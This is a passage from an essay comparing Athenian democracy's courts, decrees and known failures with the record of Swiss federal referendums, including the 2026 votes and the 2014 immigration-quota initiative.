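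The 35 known cases are too few to establish a conviction rate, since they make up less than a twentieth of the estimated total. The politician Aristophon is said to have claimed 75 acquittals in these suits. Kucharski (2021), in *Hyperides and Aristophon*, notes that the orator Hyperides is the only prosecutor known to have convicted him. If Aristophon's figure and Hansen's estimate are both right, Aristophon alone was the defendant in almost a tenth of all cases, so he was probably exaggerating. But the claim would have made little sense unless politicians prosecuted one another constantly.

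Lyttkens and colleagues suggest why there were so many suits over honours. Most citizens cared little whether a benefactor received a gold crown, so they would have voted for the politician they trusted. A trial therefore worked as an opinion poll on the politicians. Suppose two politicians divide the year's 6,000 jurors between them and a lottery picks 501 for the case. A politician backed by 51% of the 6,000 wins 68% of the time. With 60% he almost always wins, because his rival, with 40%, has a chance of about one in 900,000. After a few trials, each side would know who could get a decree past the courts, and the weaker politician would have less reason to try.

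The authors think that this made Athenian policy steadier, because a decree that met opposition in effect needed two majorities, one in the assembly and one in a jury. That reasoning is sound if jurors judged the politician and ignored the law. To the extent that they did, the suit favoured whichever politician was popular with older citizens, even if he was a demagogue. Schwartzberg, in the same authors' summary, argues instead that stability came from the threat of punishment, which made existing laws more credible. Both effects could have operated together, but neither is easy to measure, because there is no record of the proposals that politicians were too cautious to make.

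The best-known of these trials arose from Ctesiphon's proposal in 336 BC to award Demosthenes a gold crown. Aeschines, a rival of Demosthenes, prosecuted Ctesiphon, partly because Demosthenes held an office and had not yet passed his audit. The case came to trial only in 330 BC, so the suit held up the crown for six years. Aeschines and Demosthenes both spent much of their time on Demosthenes's whole career and his policy towards Macedon, including the war Athens had already lost. Aeschines failed to win a fifth of the votes and left Athens.

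### Eighty-one years

The restored democracy lasted from 403 to 322 BC without another coup, an impressive record after two in seven years. This doesn't prove that the restraints worked, because the democracy had also survived for 97 years before 411 BC, mostly without any of them. Both oligarchies had followed military disasters, so a better test came in 338 BC, when Philip defeated Athens and its allies at Chaeronea. The Athenians did not vote their democracy away, but Philip, unlike Lysander, did not impose an oligarchy on them.

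In *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)*, Carugati and Ober describe how the city recovered and became a major centre of trade and culture. Prosperity and the memory of the Thirty may have protected the democracy as much as the courts did. The democracy ended in 322 BC, when Athens lost another war against Macedon and the victors restricted political rights to men with at least 2,000 drachmas of property.

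## Whether the famous failures were typical of Athens

Athenian democracy lasted nearly two centuries, but its best-known mistakes fall within about twenty years, from the Mytilene decree of 427 BC to the execution of the generals in 406 BC. Athens was at war for most of that time. The detailed accounts come mainly from two men who had reasons to dislike the assembly and who described only a tiny part of what it did.

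### Two exiled historians

Thucydides was an Athenian general in 424 BC, when the Spartans took Amphipolis, a valuable colony in northern Greece. He arrived too late to save it and was exiled for the next twenty years. A late ancient biography claims that Cleon was behind the punishment. Thucydides doesn't mention this, but he shows a contempt for Cleon that he shows few others. He also thought that the best government Athens had in his lifetime came just after the Four Hundred fell in 411 BC, when only men who could afford heavy armour had full political rights.

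Xenophon came from a rich family and probably served in the cavalry under the Thirty. The Athenians later exiled him. He campaigned with the Spartans and lived for years on an estate they gave him.

Thucydides' grudge doesn't make his account false. He also mocks the Spartans for being slow, and he gave Diodotus a fine defence of open debate. But he chose which speakers his readers would hear, and in his whole history he composed speeches for only about half a dozen meetings of the Athenian assembly, all on days when a great deal was at stake. Even a perfectly fair historian of the war would have left a similar impression, because historians of a war leave out routine business such as a vote of thanks to a grain merchant.

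### Thirteen thousand decrees

Hansen (1984), in *The Number of Rhetores in the Athenian Ecclesia, 355-322 B.C.*, estimated how many decrees the assembly passed in its last 34 years. He reckoned that it met thirty times a year until about 350 BC and forty times a year after that, or about 1,300 times in all. Assuming at least nine decrees a meeting, and counting successful amendments separately, he reached a minimum of 13,000 decrees. He inferred the figure of nine from the agenda, so the total could be quite inaccurate. About 300 of these decrees survive on stone, often as a few broken lines, and other inscriptions and literature mention another 200, so historians know of less than 4% of his estimated total.

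The decrees that survive on stone are not a random sample either. In *The Selective Inscribing of Laws and Decrees in Late Classical Athens*, Lambert (2016) sorted the inscribed measures of 352–322 BC by subject and compared them with the measures of the politician Demosthenes, nearly all of which are known from literary texts.

| Subject | Measures on stone | Demosthenes's measures |
|---|---|---|
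| Honours | 180 (87%) | 11 (26%) |
| Religion | 9 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Treaties and other foreign policy | 13 (6%) | 3 (7%) |
| Other | 4 (2%) | 28 (65%) |

Lambert explains the difference by how long each decree was meant to last. The Athenians carved treaties and honours for benefactors because these were supposed to hold for all time. Orders to move troops, send envoys or arrest someone soon lost their purpose, so they went only into the archive, on papyrus that has perished. The one inscribed decree of the period ordering a military expedition survives because officials copied it into a naval inventory.

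Literature has its own bias, and someone who read only the speeches would think that Demosthenes dominated the assembly. Among the decrees whose proposer Hansen could name, Demosthenes moved 38 of the 98 that come from literature but only one of the 85 that come from inscriptions.

The inscriptions therefore preserve mainly decisions that were unlikely to go badly wrong, while literature preserves the ones that people disputed. The Athenians seldom carved decrees such as an order to kill the men of a captured city, so the hundreds of surviving decrees that award crowns or thanks can't show that such orders were rare.

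### Cleon and the demagogues

Almost everything known about Cleon comes from people who disliked him. The *Constitution of the Athenians* claims that he corrupted the people more than anyone else, and that he was the first to shout and hurl abuse from the speaker's platform and to hitch up his cloak while speaking. In the *Knights*, a comedy of 424 BC, Aristophanes turned him into a slave who cheats his gullible old master, Demos ("the People"). Aristophanes had a quarrel with Cleon, who had attacked him over an earlier play. The Athenians gave the *Knights* first prize and soon afterwards elected Cleon general, so they evidently knew the case against him and either didn't believe it or didn't mind.

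The historian Moses Finley, in "Athenian Demagogues" (1962), argued that demagogues were a structural part of the system. Athens had no parties and no government with a majority it could rely on until the next election. A leader had to turn up in person and win each vote by speaking, while rivals tried to displace him in front of the same crowd. Pericles worked under the same conditions as Cleon, whose money came from a tannery and whose manners offended the rich. Finley concluded that historians should stop using "demagogue" as a condemnation and judge each leader by what he achieved.

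Finley is right that a democracy like Athens needed persuasive speakers. That need explains why there were men like Cleon, but any of them may still have won votes by flattery, fear or falsehood. This has to be judged case by case, and Pylos in 425 BC is a good test because Cleon gave the assembly two important pieces of advice within a few months.

An Athenian force had fortified Pylos, on the Spartan side of the Peloponnese, and trapped 420 Spartan soldiers on an island beside it. Sparta offered peace to get them back. Cleon persuaded the assembly to demand territory that Athens had given up twenty years earlier. When the envoys asked to negotiate in private, he accused them of bad faith, and the talks collapsed. Thucydides writes that as the blockade dragged on, the Athenians regretted turning down the offer.

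Cleon then claimed that the messengers from Pylos were lying, and said that if the generals were real men they would sail out and capture the island. Nicias, one of the generals, told him to do it himself. Cleon tried to back out, but the crowd shouted at him to sail. He promised that within twenty days he would bring the Spartans back alive or kill them on the spot. Some citizens laughed, and Thucydides calls the promise mad, but Cleon kept it and brought home 292 prisoners. Sparta stopped its invasions of Attica for fear that the Athenians would kill the prisoners.

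Cleon fits the hostile portrait fairly well in the peace talks, where he seems to have changed the outcome by accusing the envoys of dishonesty. In the second debate he blustered and the crowd shouted, but the attack that followed was one of Athens' greatest successes of the war. A noisy meeting is therefore not good evidence of a bad decision, although the general Demosthenes (not the politician of the same name), who was already at Pylos, did most of the planning for the attack.

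The decrees also count against the idea that a handful of orators controlled everything. Hansen found 82 named proposers behind 181 decrees, and about half of the inscribed decrees came from men who appear as proposers only once. He infers that hundreds of citizens proposed decrees in those 34 years. But many of these decrees granted minor honours, and some proposers were acting for other men. Stephanus had successfully prosecuted Apollodorus's decree on the festival fund. Apollodorus later accused him of starting his career by taking pay to put his name to other men's proposals.

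### What speakers and generals risked

An Athenian politician who gave bad advice could be put to death. Besides the suit against unlawful proposals, he could face *eisangelia*, or impeachment, for treason, bribery and other serious offences against the state. In his 1975 study of the procedure, Hansen counted about 130 cases. He estimated that at least two members of every board of ten generals were impeached at some point in their careers. His estimate may be too high, because generals who got into trouble were more likely to be recorded than those who served quietly.

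The total is now in dispute. Harris argues that a prosecutor began an impeachment by filing a written charge with officials, as in other public cases, and so accepts only seventeen of the cases as certain. Kucharski (2026), in *How to Impeach in Classical Athens*, defends the older view that the accuser usually began in the assembly. His best evidence is a speech for a defendant named Lycophron, whose relatives had to write to tell him what his accusers had said in the assembly when they submitted the impeachment. Kucharski's argument is stronger, but the answer makes little difference to how dangerous public life was, because Harris mostly assigns the disputed trials to other procedures, and a general condemned after an audit was no safer than one condemned by impeachment.

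Fewer of these men died than were sentenced to death. Many left the country before their trial, and the court condemned them in their absence. Loddo (2019), in *Voluntary Exile and Eisangelia in Athens*, cites four ambassadors who had negotiated with Sparta in 392/391 BC. Demosthenes reports that the Athenians sentenced them to death, while the historian Philochorus reports that the Athenians exiled the men. Hansen reconciled such accounts by supposing the court changed the sentence to exile. Loddo instead thinks the men became outlaws. The state confiscated their property, wrote their names on a bronze pillar and sometimes offered a reward for them.

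The voters risked no such penalty in court, as Diodotus had complained and the historian Jennifer Tolbert Roberts observes in a passage quoted in *Dangerous Counsel*. Finley would have replied that many of those who voted for a war then had to row or fight in it, a harsher penalty than any court could impose. But old men and anyone else who stayed at home did not face that penalty.

Fear of prosecution did not paralyse every commander. Morassi (2022), in *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, finds that the assembly usually set the aim of a campaign and left the method to the generals, whose proposals it mostly accepted. In 412 BC the general Phrynichus refused to fight a Spartan fleet of uncertain size, telling his colleagues that he would not risk the ships just to avoid looking like a coward. Thucydides praises him for it. But within months the assembly dismissed Phrynichus, after Pisander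 accused him of betraying an ally he had left behind, so Nicias had reason to worry about the same voters when he was at Syracuse.

Morassi's findings also affect who deserves the blame for which failures. Of the instructions an earlier scholar had collected, only six, less than a quarter, told the generals in detail what to do. Ancient writers may have left out such details when they didn't matter to the story, but four of the six concerned terms of surrender or the treatment of prisoners. The generals had often chosen the plans for the campaigns Athens lost, but orders to kill captives were more likely to have come from the assembly.

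### How well Athens did overall

Finley thought the system worked, since Athens was the richest, strongest and most stable city in Greece for nearly two hundred years. Ober tried to measure that success in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008). He used a modern inventory of about a thousand Greek city-states and scored the 164 for which it gave enough information. The score combined the size of a city's territory, its public buildings, its international activity and its fame, which he judged by the length of its entry in the inventory. Athens came first, ahead of its great rivals Syracuse and Sparta. He also compared periods of Athenian history and found that the city tended to do better when it was more democratic.

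Ober's explanation is that Athenian institutions pooled knowledge scattered among many people. The clearest example is the Council of 500, where each tribe's fifty councillors came from the coast, the inland villages, and the city and its surroundings. They worked together every day while they served as the presiding committee. A farmer could learn which of his colleagues understood ships or silver, and whose judgement to trust. Nobody could serve more than twice, so thousands of men passed through the council and took their contacts home. Ober also argues that citizens who could watch one another's reactions in the assembly found it easier to act together afterwards.

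The measure has weaknesses. Much of the Greek literature that survives is Athenian, which makes Athens look famous. Athens already had a large territory before it became a democracy. Syracuse was a democracy for about sixty years, including when it destroyed the Athenian fleet, so it is not a clean example of a non-democratic city to compare with Athens.

Athens also drew wealth from its empire's tribute and from the silver that slaves mined at Laurion. The fourth century provides a partial test of how much the tribute mattered, because Athens lost its empire in 404 BC and recovered anyway. Slavery existed across Greece, so it can't by itself explain why Athens did better than its neighbours, though few of them had mines on that scale.

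How Athens used its silver was partly a test of its voters. According to Herodotus, who wrote the history of the Persian Wars, the Athenians were about to share out the revenue from their silver mines at ten drachmas a man when the politician Themistocles persuaded them to build warships instead. A few years later those ships helped defeat the Persians at Salamis. The citizens had given up a cash payment for a fleet, the opposite of what critics of democracy expect. But a city without silver would not have had this choice, and wealth could also have supported democracy by paying for juries and assemblies.

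Even if Ober is right about the cause, he measured how well Athens flourished, not how well it treated anyone else. Athens grew richer partly by seizing land on Lesbos and drawing rents from the Lesbians, and a massacre that frightened other allies into paying tribute would also have enriched it.

### What oligarchies did in the same war

Sparta, Athens's main enemy, also had an assembly, but kings, elders and annual magistrates called ephors guided it, and few Greeks would have called Sparta a democracy. Thucydides writes that at the start of the war the Spartans killed everyone they captured at sea, including traders from neutral cities. In 427 BC the Spartan admiral Alcidas, who had failed to relieve Mytilene, stopped on the coast of Asia and killed most of his prisoners. In the winter before the Athenians attacked Melos, the Spartans captured Hysiae, a small town belonging to Argos, and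 killed all the free men they caught there.

Spartans could also be hasty. In 432 BC they voted for war by shouting, then voted again by standing in two groups because an ephor said he couldn't tell which shout was louder. Thucydides reports that after years of setbacks they came to think they had been in the wrong. In 418 BC they were so angry with King Agis for letting an enemy army escape that they wanted to demolish his house and fine him 100,000 drachmas. Agis asked for a chance to make up for it, which was more than the Arginusae generals later asked of the Athenians. The Spartans agreed and gave him ten advisers, and later that year he won the largest land battle of the war.

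Oligarchic Sparta showed restraint when Athens surrendered in 404 BC. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused. Xenophon writes that they did so because Athens had done great service to Greece in the Persian Wars. They may also have wanted to keep Thebes from growing too strong. But a few months later, the Thirty, the oligarchs then ruling Athens, began killing Athenians under the protection of a Spartan garrison.

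Democracy therefore doesn't explain why Greeks killed captives. The comparison can't go much further, because much more evidence survives about how Athens made decisions than about how Sparta did. The Athenians argued in front of thousands of witnesses, so historians could learn who had spoken and how the crowd had changed its mind. Thucydides complains about the secrecy of the Spartan state, and no one recorded whether the ephors ever ordered a massacre and reversed the decision overnight.

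### An error rate

A failure rate based on the number of decrees would flatter the assembly, because most decrees would have been routine and the known failures are only the ones that two or three writers thought worth recording. Suppose that the assembly met thirty times a year between 427 and 406 BC and passed nine decrees at each meeting, as Hansen estimates for the first half of the fourth century BC. It would then have passed about 5,700 decrees, and if ten of them were disasters or crimes, the failure rate would be less than one in 500.

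Thucydides reports at least five occasions in the Peloponnesian War when the Athenians had to decide what to do with a captured population. In 424 BC they let most of the people of Cythera, an island off the Peloponnese, keep their homes and pay tribute. That same year they executed all their prisoners from Aegina, whom they had driven from their island seven years earlier, because of an old hatred. They killed the men of Scione and Melos, and they voted to kill the men of Mytilene but changed their minds. Thucydides doesn't describe a vote about Melos, though there probably was one. The Athenians chose to kill in four of these five cases, including the one they reversed.

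Five cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and Thucydides may have left out cities that Athens treated mildly, but the five cases do show that the first Mytilene decree was not an anomaly. Such killings did not end with the war. According to Diodorus, the Athenian general Chares captured Sestos, on the Hellespont, in 353 BC, killed the men and enslaved everyone else, though it isn't clear whether the assembly had ordered this.

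Historians cannot make a comparable count of impulsive decisions. They would need to know how the same voters felt about each decree a few days later, but nearly all of the thousands of decrees the assembly passed are themselves unrecorded.

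## Swiss federal votes since 1848

The Swiss record, unlike the Athenian one, is complete. The Swiss government's *Popular votes* lists every federal proposal since 1848 with its result. By April 2026 voters had gone to the polls 330 times, and they went three more times that year. Voters often decide several questions on the same day, so the total is roughly 700 questions. Kübler (2024) calculates in *Citizen participation through direct legislation* that Switzerland held 625 of the world's 1,372 national referendums between 1900 and 2023.

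### How often voters followed the government

Kübler also calculated how often the government got the result it wanted. In the table, the first figure is the number of votes and the percentage is the share the government won.

| Kind of vote | 1848–1900 | 1901–1960 | 1961–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional referendum | 26 (30%) | 39 (44%) | 128 (68%) | 193 (58%) |
| Mandatory referendum | 27 (48%) | 61 (75%) | 152 (75%) | 240 (73%) |
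| Popular initiative | 5 (80%) | 41 (87%) | 174 (91%) | 220 (90%) |
| All votes | 58 (43%) | 141 (69%) | 454 (78%) | 653 (74%) |

In a referendum, the government wins when voters approve what parliament has passed. It usually opposes initiatives, so it wins those votes when voters reject the proposal.

Voters have become much more willing to accept new laws. They rejected more than two-thirds of those challenged before 1900, approved about half of those challenged between 1900 and 1960, and approved more than two-thirds of those challenged after 1960. Giovanoli (1932) counted 106 proposals of all kinds from 1874 to 1931, of which voters accepted 53.

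Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025) lists 215 optional referendums, 58% of them accepted, and 236 initiatives, 11% of them accepted, up to February 2025. Later votes had raised the totals to about 220 optional referendums and nearly 250 initiatives by November 2026.

Successful initiatives used to be very rare. They have become more common mostly because the Swiss vote on more initiatives. Swissinfo counts 26 successes between 1891 and 2024, 14 of them in the 21st century, and the fireworks ban of November 2026 added another. Swissinfo also reports that the Swiss voted on fewer than one initiative a year until 1970 and have voted on more than four a year this century. On those figures, about one in seven or eight has passed since 2000, compared with roughly one in eleven before, so voters have also become somewhat more willing to pass them.

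The requirement for a majority of cantons has seldom decided the outcome of an initiative. Only two initiatives, one in 1955 and one in 2020, have won the popular vote but failed to win a majority of cantons.

Turnout has varied widely. Moneytoday's *Entwicklung der Stimmbeteiligung bei eidgenössischen Volksabstimmungen* reproduces official yearly figures, including 80.5% in 1933, 32.1% in 1975 and 52.4% in 2014. Turnout averaged 45% over a recent ten-year period, according to Swissinfo.

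### One initiative from draft to ballot

The "Cash is freedom" initiative, which was put to a vote in March 2026, shows how long a proposal can take to reach voters and how it can change before then. Its sponsors wanted the constitution to guarantee that coins or banknotes would always be available.

An initiative committee has eighteen months to collect its signatures. Once it hands them in, the Federal Council has a year to send parliament its opinion, including on whether the initiative is valid, or eighteen months if it drafts a counter-proposal. Parliament must decide on its recommendation within thirty months of receiving the signatures, and can take another year if it is working on a counter-proposal. The vote must follow within ten months.

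An initiative that used all the time allowed would take almost five years from the first signature to the ballot, or almost six with a counter-proposal. The public campaign takes up only the last few months, but opponents can study the wording from the start.

Parliament agreed with the aim of the cash initiative but not its text, so it wrote a direct counter-proposal that moved existing rules on the currency and the supply of cash from ordinary law into the constitution. Voters rejected the initiative, with 54.4% against, and accepted the counter-proposal, with 73.4% in favour and a majority in every canton, according to gfs.bern (2026), a research institute that surveyed 3,271 voters afterwards for the Federal Chancellery. At least a quarter of voters must have approved the counter-proposal while rejecting the initiative.

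Schena (2026), in *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation*, concludes from the same survey that most people accepted there was a problem and preferred the more moderate solution. The sponsors lost the vote but got much of what they asked for. A table of accepted and rejected initiatives does not show results like this one, or the initiatives that committees withdraw after parliament passes a law to satisfy them.

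### How the threat of a referendum changes laws

Voters rarely get to decide on an ordinary law. In the last decade, Kübler reports, opponents forced a referendum on about 5% of the acts parliament passed. Voters approved more than 70% of those, so they overturned only one or two of every hundred laws. He thinks the referendum has its main effect earlier, while politicians are writing the law and know that voters could reject it.

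The liberals who had won the civil war of 1847 dominated the Swiss government for decades. After Switzerland introduced the optional referendum in 1874, their conservative opponents used it to defeat one law after another. The liberals eventually brought the conservatives into the government, and the first conservative minister took office in 1892. Other parties that had shown they could win referendums joined later. Since 1959 the government has included the four largest parties, which together have always had more than 70% of the vote in federal elections. This coalition is far larger than it needs to be to pass laws in parliament.

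The government also changed how it prepares a bill. Before sending it to parliament, officials ask parties, business federations, unions and other organisations for their views. They listen most closely to groups with the money and members to collect 50,000 signatures and fight a campaign. If such a group objects strongly, the government often waters down the bill. Parliament then seeks a broad majority, because bills that divide it also tend to do badly with voters.

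Even a broad coalition can misjudge the public. In 2021 voters rejected a law on electronic identity that would have let private companies provide essential parts of the service. Parliament learned from the defeat what voters objected to and replaced the law with a mainly state-run system. Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026) report in *The World of Referendums* that the new system passed in September 2025 with about 50.4% of the vote, so almost half of voters still opposed it.

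Kübler's explanation fits the rise in the government's success rate, but the timing can't prove it. The religious and regional conflicts of the 19th century faded over the same period, which would have made laws easier to pass anyway. He cites some support from a study of 25 European Union countries, in which strong direct democracy went together with broad coalitions.

The same process may also favour organised interests. A business federation can threaten a referendum more credibly than people who have no organisation, so it can win concessions in private that the public never votes on.

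### The votes of 2026

The table covers three of the four days on which the Swiss voted in 2026. The table and the counts below leave out the two votes held on 14 June. According to Swissinfo's *June 14 votes* (2026), these were on an initiative to keep the population below ten million and on tighter access to civilian service, the alternative to military service.

| Date | Proposal | Kind of vote | Result |
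|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Guarantee the supply of cash | Initiative | Rejected, 54.4% no |
| 8 March | Milder text on cash | Direct counter-proposal | Accepted, 73.4% yes |
| 8 March | Cut the public broadcasting fee to 200 francs | Initiative | Rejected, 61.9% no |
| 8 March | Create a climate fund | Initiative | Rejected, 70.7% no |
| 8 March | Tax spouses separately | Optional referendum | Accepted, 54.3% yes |
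| 27 September | Write a stricter neutrality into the constitution | Initiative | Rejected, 70.1% no |
| 27 September | Produce more food at home, with less livestock | Initiative | Rejected, 72.5% no |
| 29 November | Raise value-added tax to help fund pensions | Mandatory referendum | Rejected, 55.2% no |
| 29 November | Ban noisy fireworks | Initiative | Accepted, 59.8% yes |
| 29 November | Remove tax disadvantages for married couples | Initiative | Rejected, 58.9% no |
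| 29 November | Ease arms exports | Optional referendum | Accepted, 54.3% yes |

Voters accepted four of the eleven proposals, and the one on cash changed little in practice, so only three clearly altered the status quo. Only one of the seven initiatives passed. According to Labud and colleagues, voters had accepted two of five proposals the year before and rejected all three initiatives, including a tax on very large inheritances that 78% opposed.

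Voters turned down initiatives from both the left and the right. Schena found that the broadcasting cut drew support mainly from the right and the climate fund mainly from the left, and neither campaign persuaded many people outside its own camp. In September every canton rejected the initiatives on neutrality and food security, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026).

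The tax rise was the government's clearest defeat. It would have helped pay for an extra pension payment that voters had approved two years earlier. Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026) reports that 21.5 of the 23 cantonal votes went against it (six of the 26 cantons have only half a vote each).

Opponents of the arms law objected to it for incompatible reasons. The law allows 36 mostly Western countries to buy Swiss weapons under certain conditions even when they are at war. Pacifists, the Greens and the Social Democrats thought it went too far. Other critics supported the idea but objected that Ukraine was still excluded. A law can fail this way even when most voters agree with its general aim, because they can't give their reasons on the ballot.

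The fireworks vote bears most directly on impulsiveness. Early polls put support at around 80%, according to Journal21, about twenty points above the final result. Some people evidently liked the idea at first and had doubts once they heard the arguments, though poll respondents and voters are not exactly the same people. The ban still passed with a majority in every canton, so it survived the kind of scrutiny that the first decree against Mytilene did not.

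Change comes slowly even after a vote. Parliament still has to write the law to enforce the fireworks ban, and separate taxation of spouses will take effect only by 2032, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026).

### Whose wishes become policy

Swiss voters can block measures they dislike without necessarily getting the policies they want. The political scientist Manuel Wagner has tested whether they get them by comparing what different groups of citizens wanted with what the state then did.

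In *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy*, Wagner (2021) collected 399 questions from more than 60 surveys between 1987 and 2017, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. He checked whether each change happened in the following years and whose opinions best predicted the outcome. He also compared the subjects citizens raised through initiatives with those the government raised.

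The issues raised by initiatives were closer to what the median voter wanted than to what the upper class wanted. The government's own agenda and the resulting policies strongly reflected the views of rich and well-educated people. Once Wagner accounted for those people's preferences, the preferences of other groups did not seem to affect policy at all. Earlier studies had found a similar tilt in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, where national referendums are rare or absent.

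Wagner has since extended the research to almost fifty years of data. Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want* reports that he again found that the political agenda is closer to average voters' concerns than in other countries, and that laws still favour the affluent and educated. This time, however, he found that these groups have less influence than they do elsewhere. The finding about the agenda looks fairly solid because it appears in both studies. The comparison with other countries on actual policy seems to depend more on which data are used.

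A known weakness of this method is that rich and middle-income people often want the same thing, and then it is impossible to tell from the result whose wishes counted. The conclusions therefore depend on the smaller number of questions on which the groups disagreed.

The limits of the initiative and the referendum may explain the pattern. Most initiatives fail and a referendum can only block a law, so parliament still writes nearly all laws. Wagner finds a bias towards the status quo, which he thinks benefits everyone, not only the rich. *Direct Democracy in Switzerland and the Effect on Public Policies* similarly finds that Swiss votes act mainly as a brake, above all through the optional referendum, and that few initiatives have expanded what the state does.

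Citizens may also gain more from direct democracy when their representatives reflect their views poorly, because there is more for a referendum to correct. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) compared surveys of Swiss voters and politicians and found that direct democracy did most to bring policy closer to public opinion where the two groups disagreed most.

### Spending, growth and satisfaction

Critics of direct democracy, including Athenian ones, have long feared that the poor majority will vote itself the money of the rich. Switzerland is a good place to test this, because some cantons give citizens much more say over spending than others.

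The studies Kübler reviews find that cantons with more direct democracy spend less, tax less, owe less and redistribute less income, the opposite of what the critics predicted. Referendums let voters veto expensive projects, and initiatives do not push spending back up, because voters tend to prefer lower taxes to more services. These cantons also have higher income per person and faster growth.

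Kübler concludes that Switzerland does well because of frequent voting, not in spite of it, but the evidence doesn't support so firm a claim. Cantons that gave their citizens more power may already have had thriftier voters, and rich cantons may find it easier to stay out of debt. Kübler himself cites Matsusaka's research on American states, where direct legislation restrained spending during only part of the 20th century. Matsusaka attributes this to direct legislation moving policy closer to what the public wants, which for some decades was low spending. If the public wanted high spending, direct legislation would presumably raise it.

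The evidence on happiness is weaker still. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more direct democracy. Later researchers, using more data, doubted that the relationship was robust. A 2012 study found no direct effect on happiness, but found that people in such cantons were more satisfied with how democracy worked.

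Stutzer has more recently studied whether initiatives make elections less extreme. In *Direct democracy and political extremism*, Schreiner and Stutzer (2026) reason that a voter with strong views on a single issue, such as immigration, may choose an extreme candidate because of it. If the voter can decide that issue in a separate ballot, a moderate candidate becomes relatively more attractive. Initiatives would then reduce support for extreme candidates, although campaigning for an initiative can also bring a party attention that helps it win seats.

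### Low turnout

If fewer than half of citizens vote, a majority of voters can be less than a quarter of the electorate. People with less education vote much less often, and Swissinfo reports that the political scientist Wolf Linder and others see features of a "middle-class" democracy in this pattern. Kübler notes that in surveys since the 1980s, about a third of those who did vote had only a very limited understanding of what they were deciding.

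Defenders answer that the non-voters change from one vote to the next. Over ten federal votes, about 20% of citizens take part every time and 20% never do, while the other 60% choose which ones to vote in. This group is more likely to vote after an intense campaign, which also leaves people better informed. In March 2026, turnout reached 55.8% because voters considered the broadcasting fee and individual taxation important. Voters who don't understand the details can also follow a party or organisation they trust, and studies find that this usually leads them to vote in line with their own preferences.

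Surveys held after each Swiss vote also provide direct evidence of what non-voters wanted, because they asked people who had stayed at home for their opinion. Heyne and Leininger note in *How Representative are Referendums?* that average turnout was only 40% between 1981 and 1999. Leininger compared the majority among all survey respondents with the official result and found that the two agreed more often than not. Agreement rose slightly with turnout.

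That is reassuring about most votes, but not about close ones. The 2025 law on electronic identity won by less than one percentage point, so it could have failed if slightly more of its opponents had voted. Because the surveys came after the vote, some non-voters may also have sided with the winner.

### Campaign money and paid signatures

Money can affect both which questions reach the ballot and who wins. According to a study that Swissinfo cites and Wagner uses, the business federation Economiesuisse won 90% of the referendum campaigns it led. A small group of firms with a lot at stake can pay for a professional campaign more easily than millions of people who would each lose a little.

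The 90% figure is weaker evidence of the power of money than it seems, because the federation can choose which campaigns to lead and may avoid those it expects to lose. If it mostly opposed initiatives, its record would be no better than the government's, since voters reject about nine in ten of them. But the government won only 78% of all votes after 1960, so if the federation's campaigns were a typical mix, siding with the government would not fully explain its success. A fair test would compare similar proposals with different amounts of campaign spending.

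Paid signature collection is a separate problem. A group with enough money can hire people to collect the signatures it needs, and collectors paid per signature have a reason to mislead passers-by or forge names. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted against banning the practice, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026).

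One reply is that signatures only force a vote, and the public can still vote no. Official signature checks should also catch many forgeries, though they can't show whether a collector lied about the proposal. Small groups may need paid help as much as rich ones.

The reply works better for initiatives than for optional referendums. A group that collects 50,000 signatures against a law stops it from taking effect until the vote, even if the group then loses. A group that can afford to do this repeatedly gains influence over bills that never reach the ballot. Electronic signatures could reduce that advantage by making collection cheaper for everyone, and parliament has signalled that it will allow trials. But cheaper collection would probably also lead to more votes, and most people already skip some of them.

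## Swiss votes that were softened, left unfunded or annulled

Swiss voters do not always get what they voted for, even when they win. Parliament has to turn a successful initiative into law, and the new text may conflict with a treaty, the budget or an earlier vote. Since 2014, parliament has weakened an initiative for immigration quotas that voters had approved, and voters have approved a larger state pension but rejected a tax to help pay for it. The Federal Supreme Court has annulled a vote because the government had misinformed the public.

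### The vote for immigration quotas

On 9 February 2014, 50.3% of voters approved an initiative by the right-wing Swiss People's Party "against mass immigration". The margin was 19,302 votes out of about 2.9 million, and the initiative won 14.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. It added an article to the constitution requiring annual quotas for immigrants and priority for Swiss citizens in the job market. The article set no number for the quotas and gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with it.

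The main conflict was with the treaty on free movement, which lets Swiss and EU citizens live and work in each other's countries if they have a job or can support themselves. Swiss voters had approved it in 2000 and twice voted to extend it to new EU members. If either side cancelled it, six other agreements, including those on trade, transport and research, would lapse too.

The EU refused to negotiate over quotas. When the Swiss government said it could no longer sign an extension of free movement to Croatia, the EU suspended talks on Swiss participation in its research and student exchange programmes.

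Parliament passed the implementing law in December 2016, two months before the deadline, and left out the quotas. In occupations with high unemployment, employers must report vacancies to the public job centres, and only people registered there can see them for the first five days. EU citizens living in Switzerland can register too, so the law doesn't favour Swiss citizens as such. The EU accepted this arrangement.

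The People's Party then asked voters directly whether to end free movement. Its initiative gave the government a year to negotiate an end to it and, if that failed, required the government to cancel the treaty. On 27 September 2020, 61.7% of voters rejected the initiative.

| Date | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Approve the first package of EU agreements, including free movement | 67.2% |
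| September 2005 | Extend free movement to the states that joined the EU in 2004 | 56.0% |
| February 2009 | Continue free movement and extend it to Bulgaria and Romania | 59.6% |
| February 2014 | Limit immigration by annual quotas | 50.3% |
| November 2014 | Limit population growth from immigration to 0.2% a year | 25.9% |
| September 2020 | End free movement with the EU | 38.3% |
| June 2026 | Keep the population below ten million | About 45% |

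### Betrayal or rescue

The People's Party accused parliament of breaking the constitution. It was right about the wording, because the article called for annual quotas and the law has none. The government had warned before the 2014 vote that quotas would endanger the agreements with the EU, so supporters of the initiative could fairly say that they had accepted this risk and that parliament had then refused to take it. They couldn't turn to the courts, because the Swiss constitution requires judges to apply federal laws even when those laws conflict with it.

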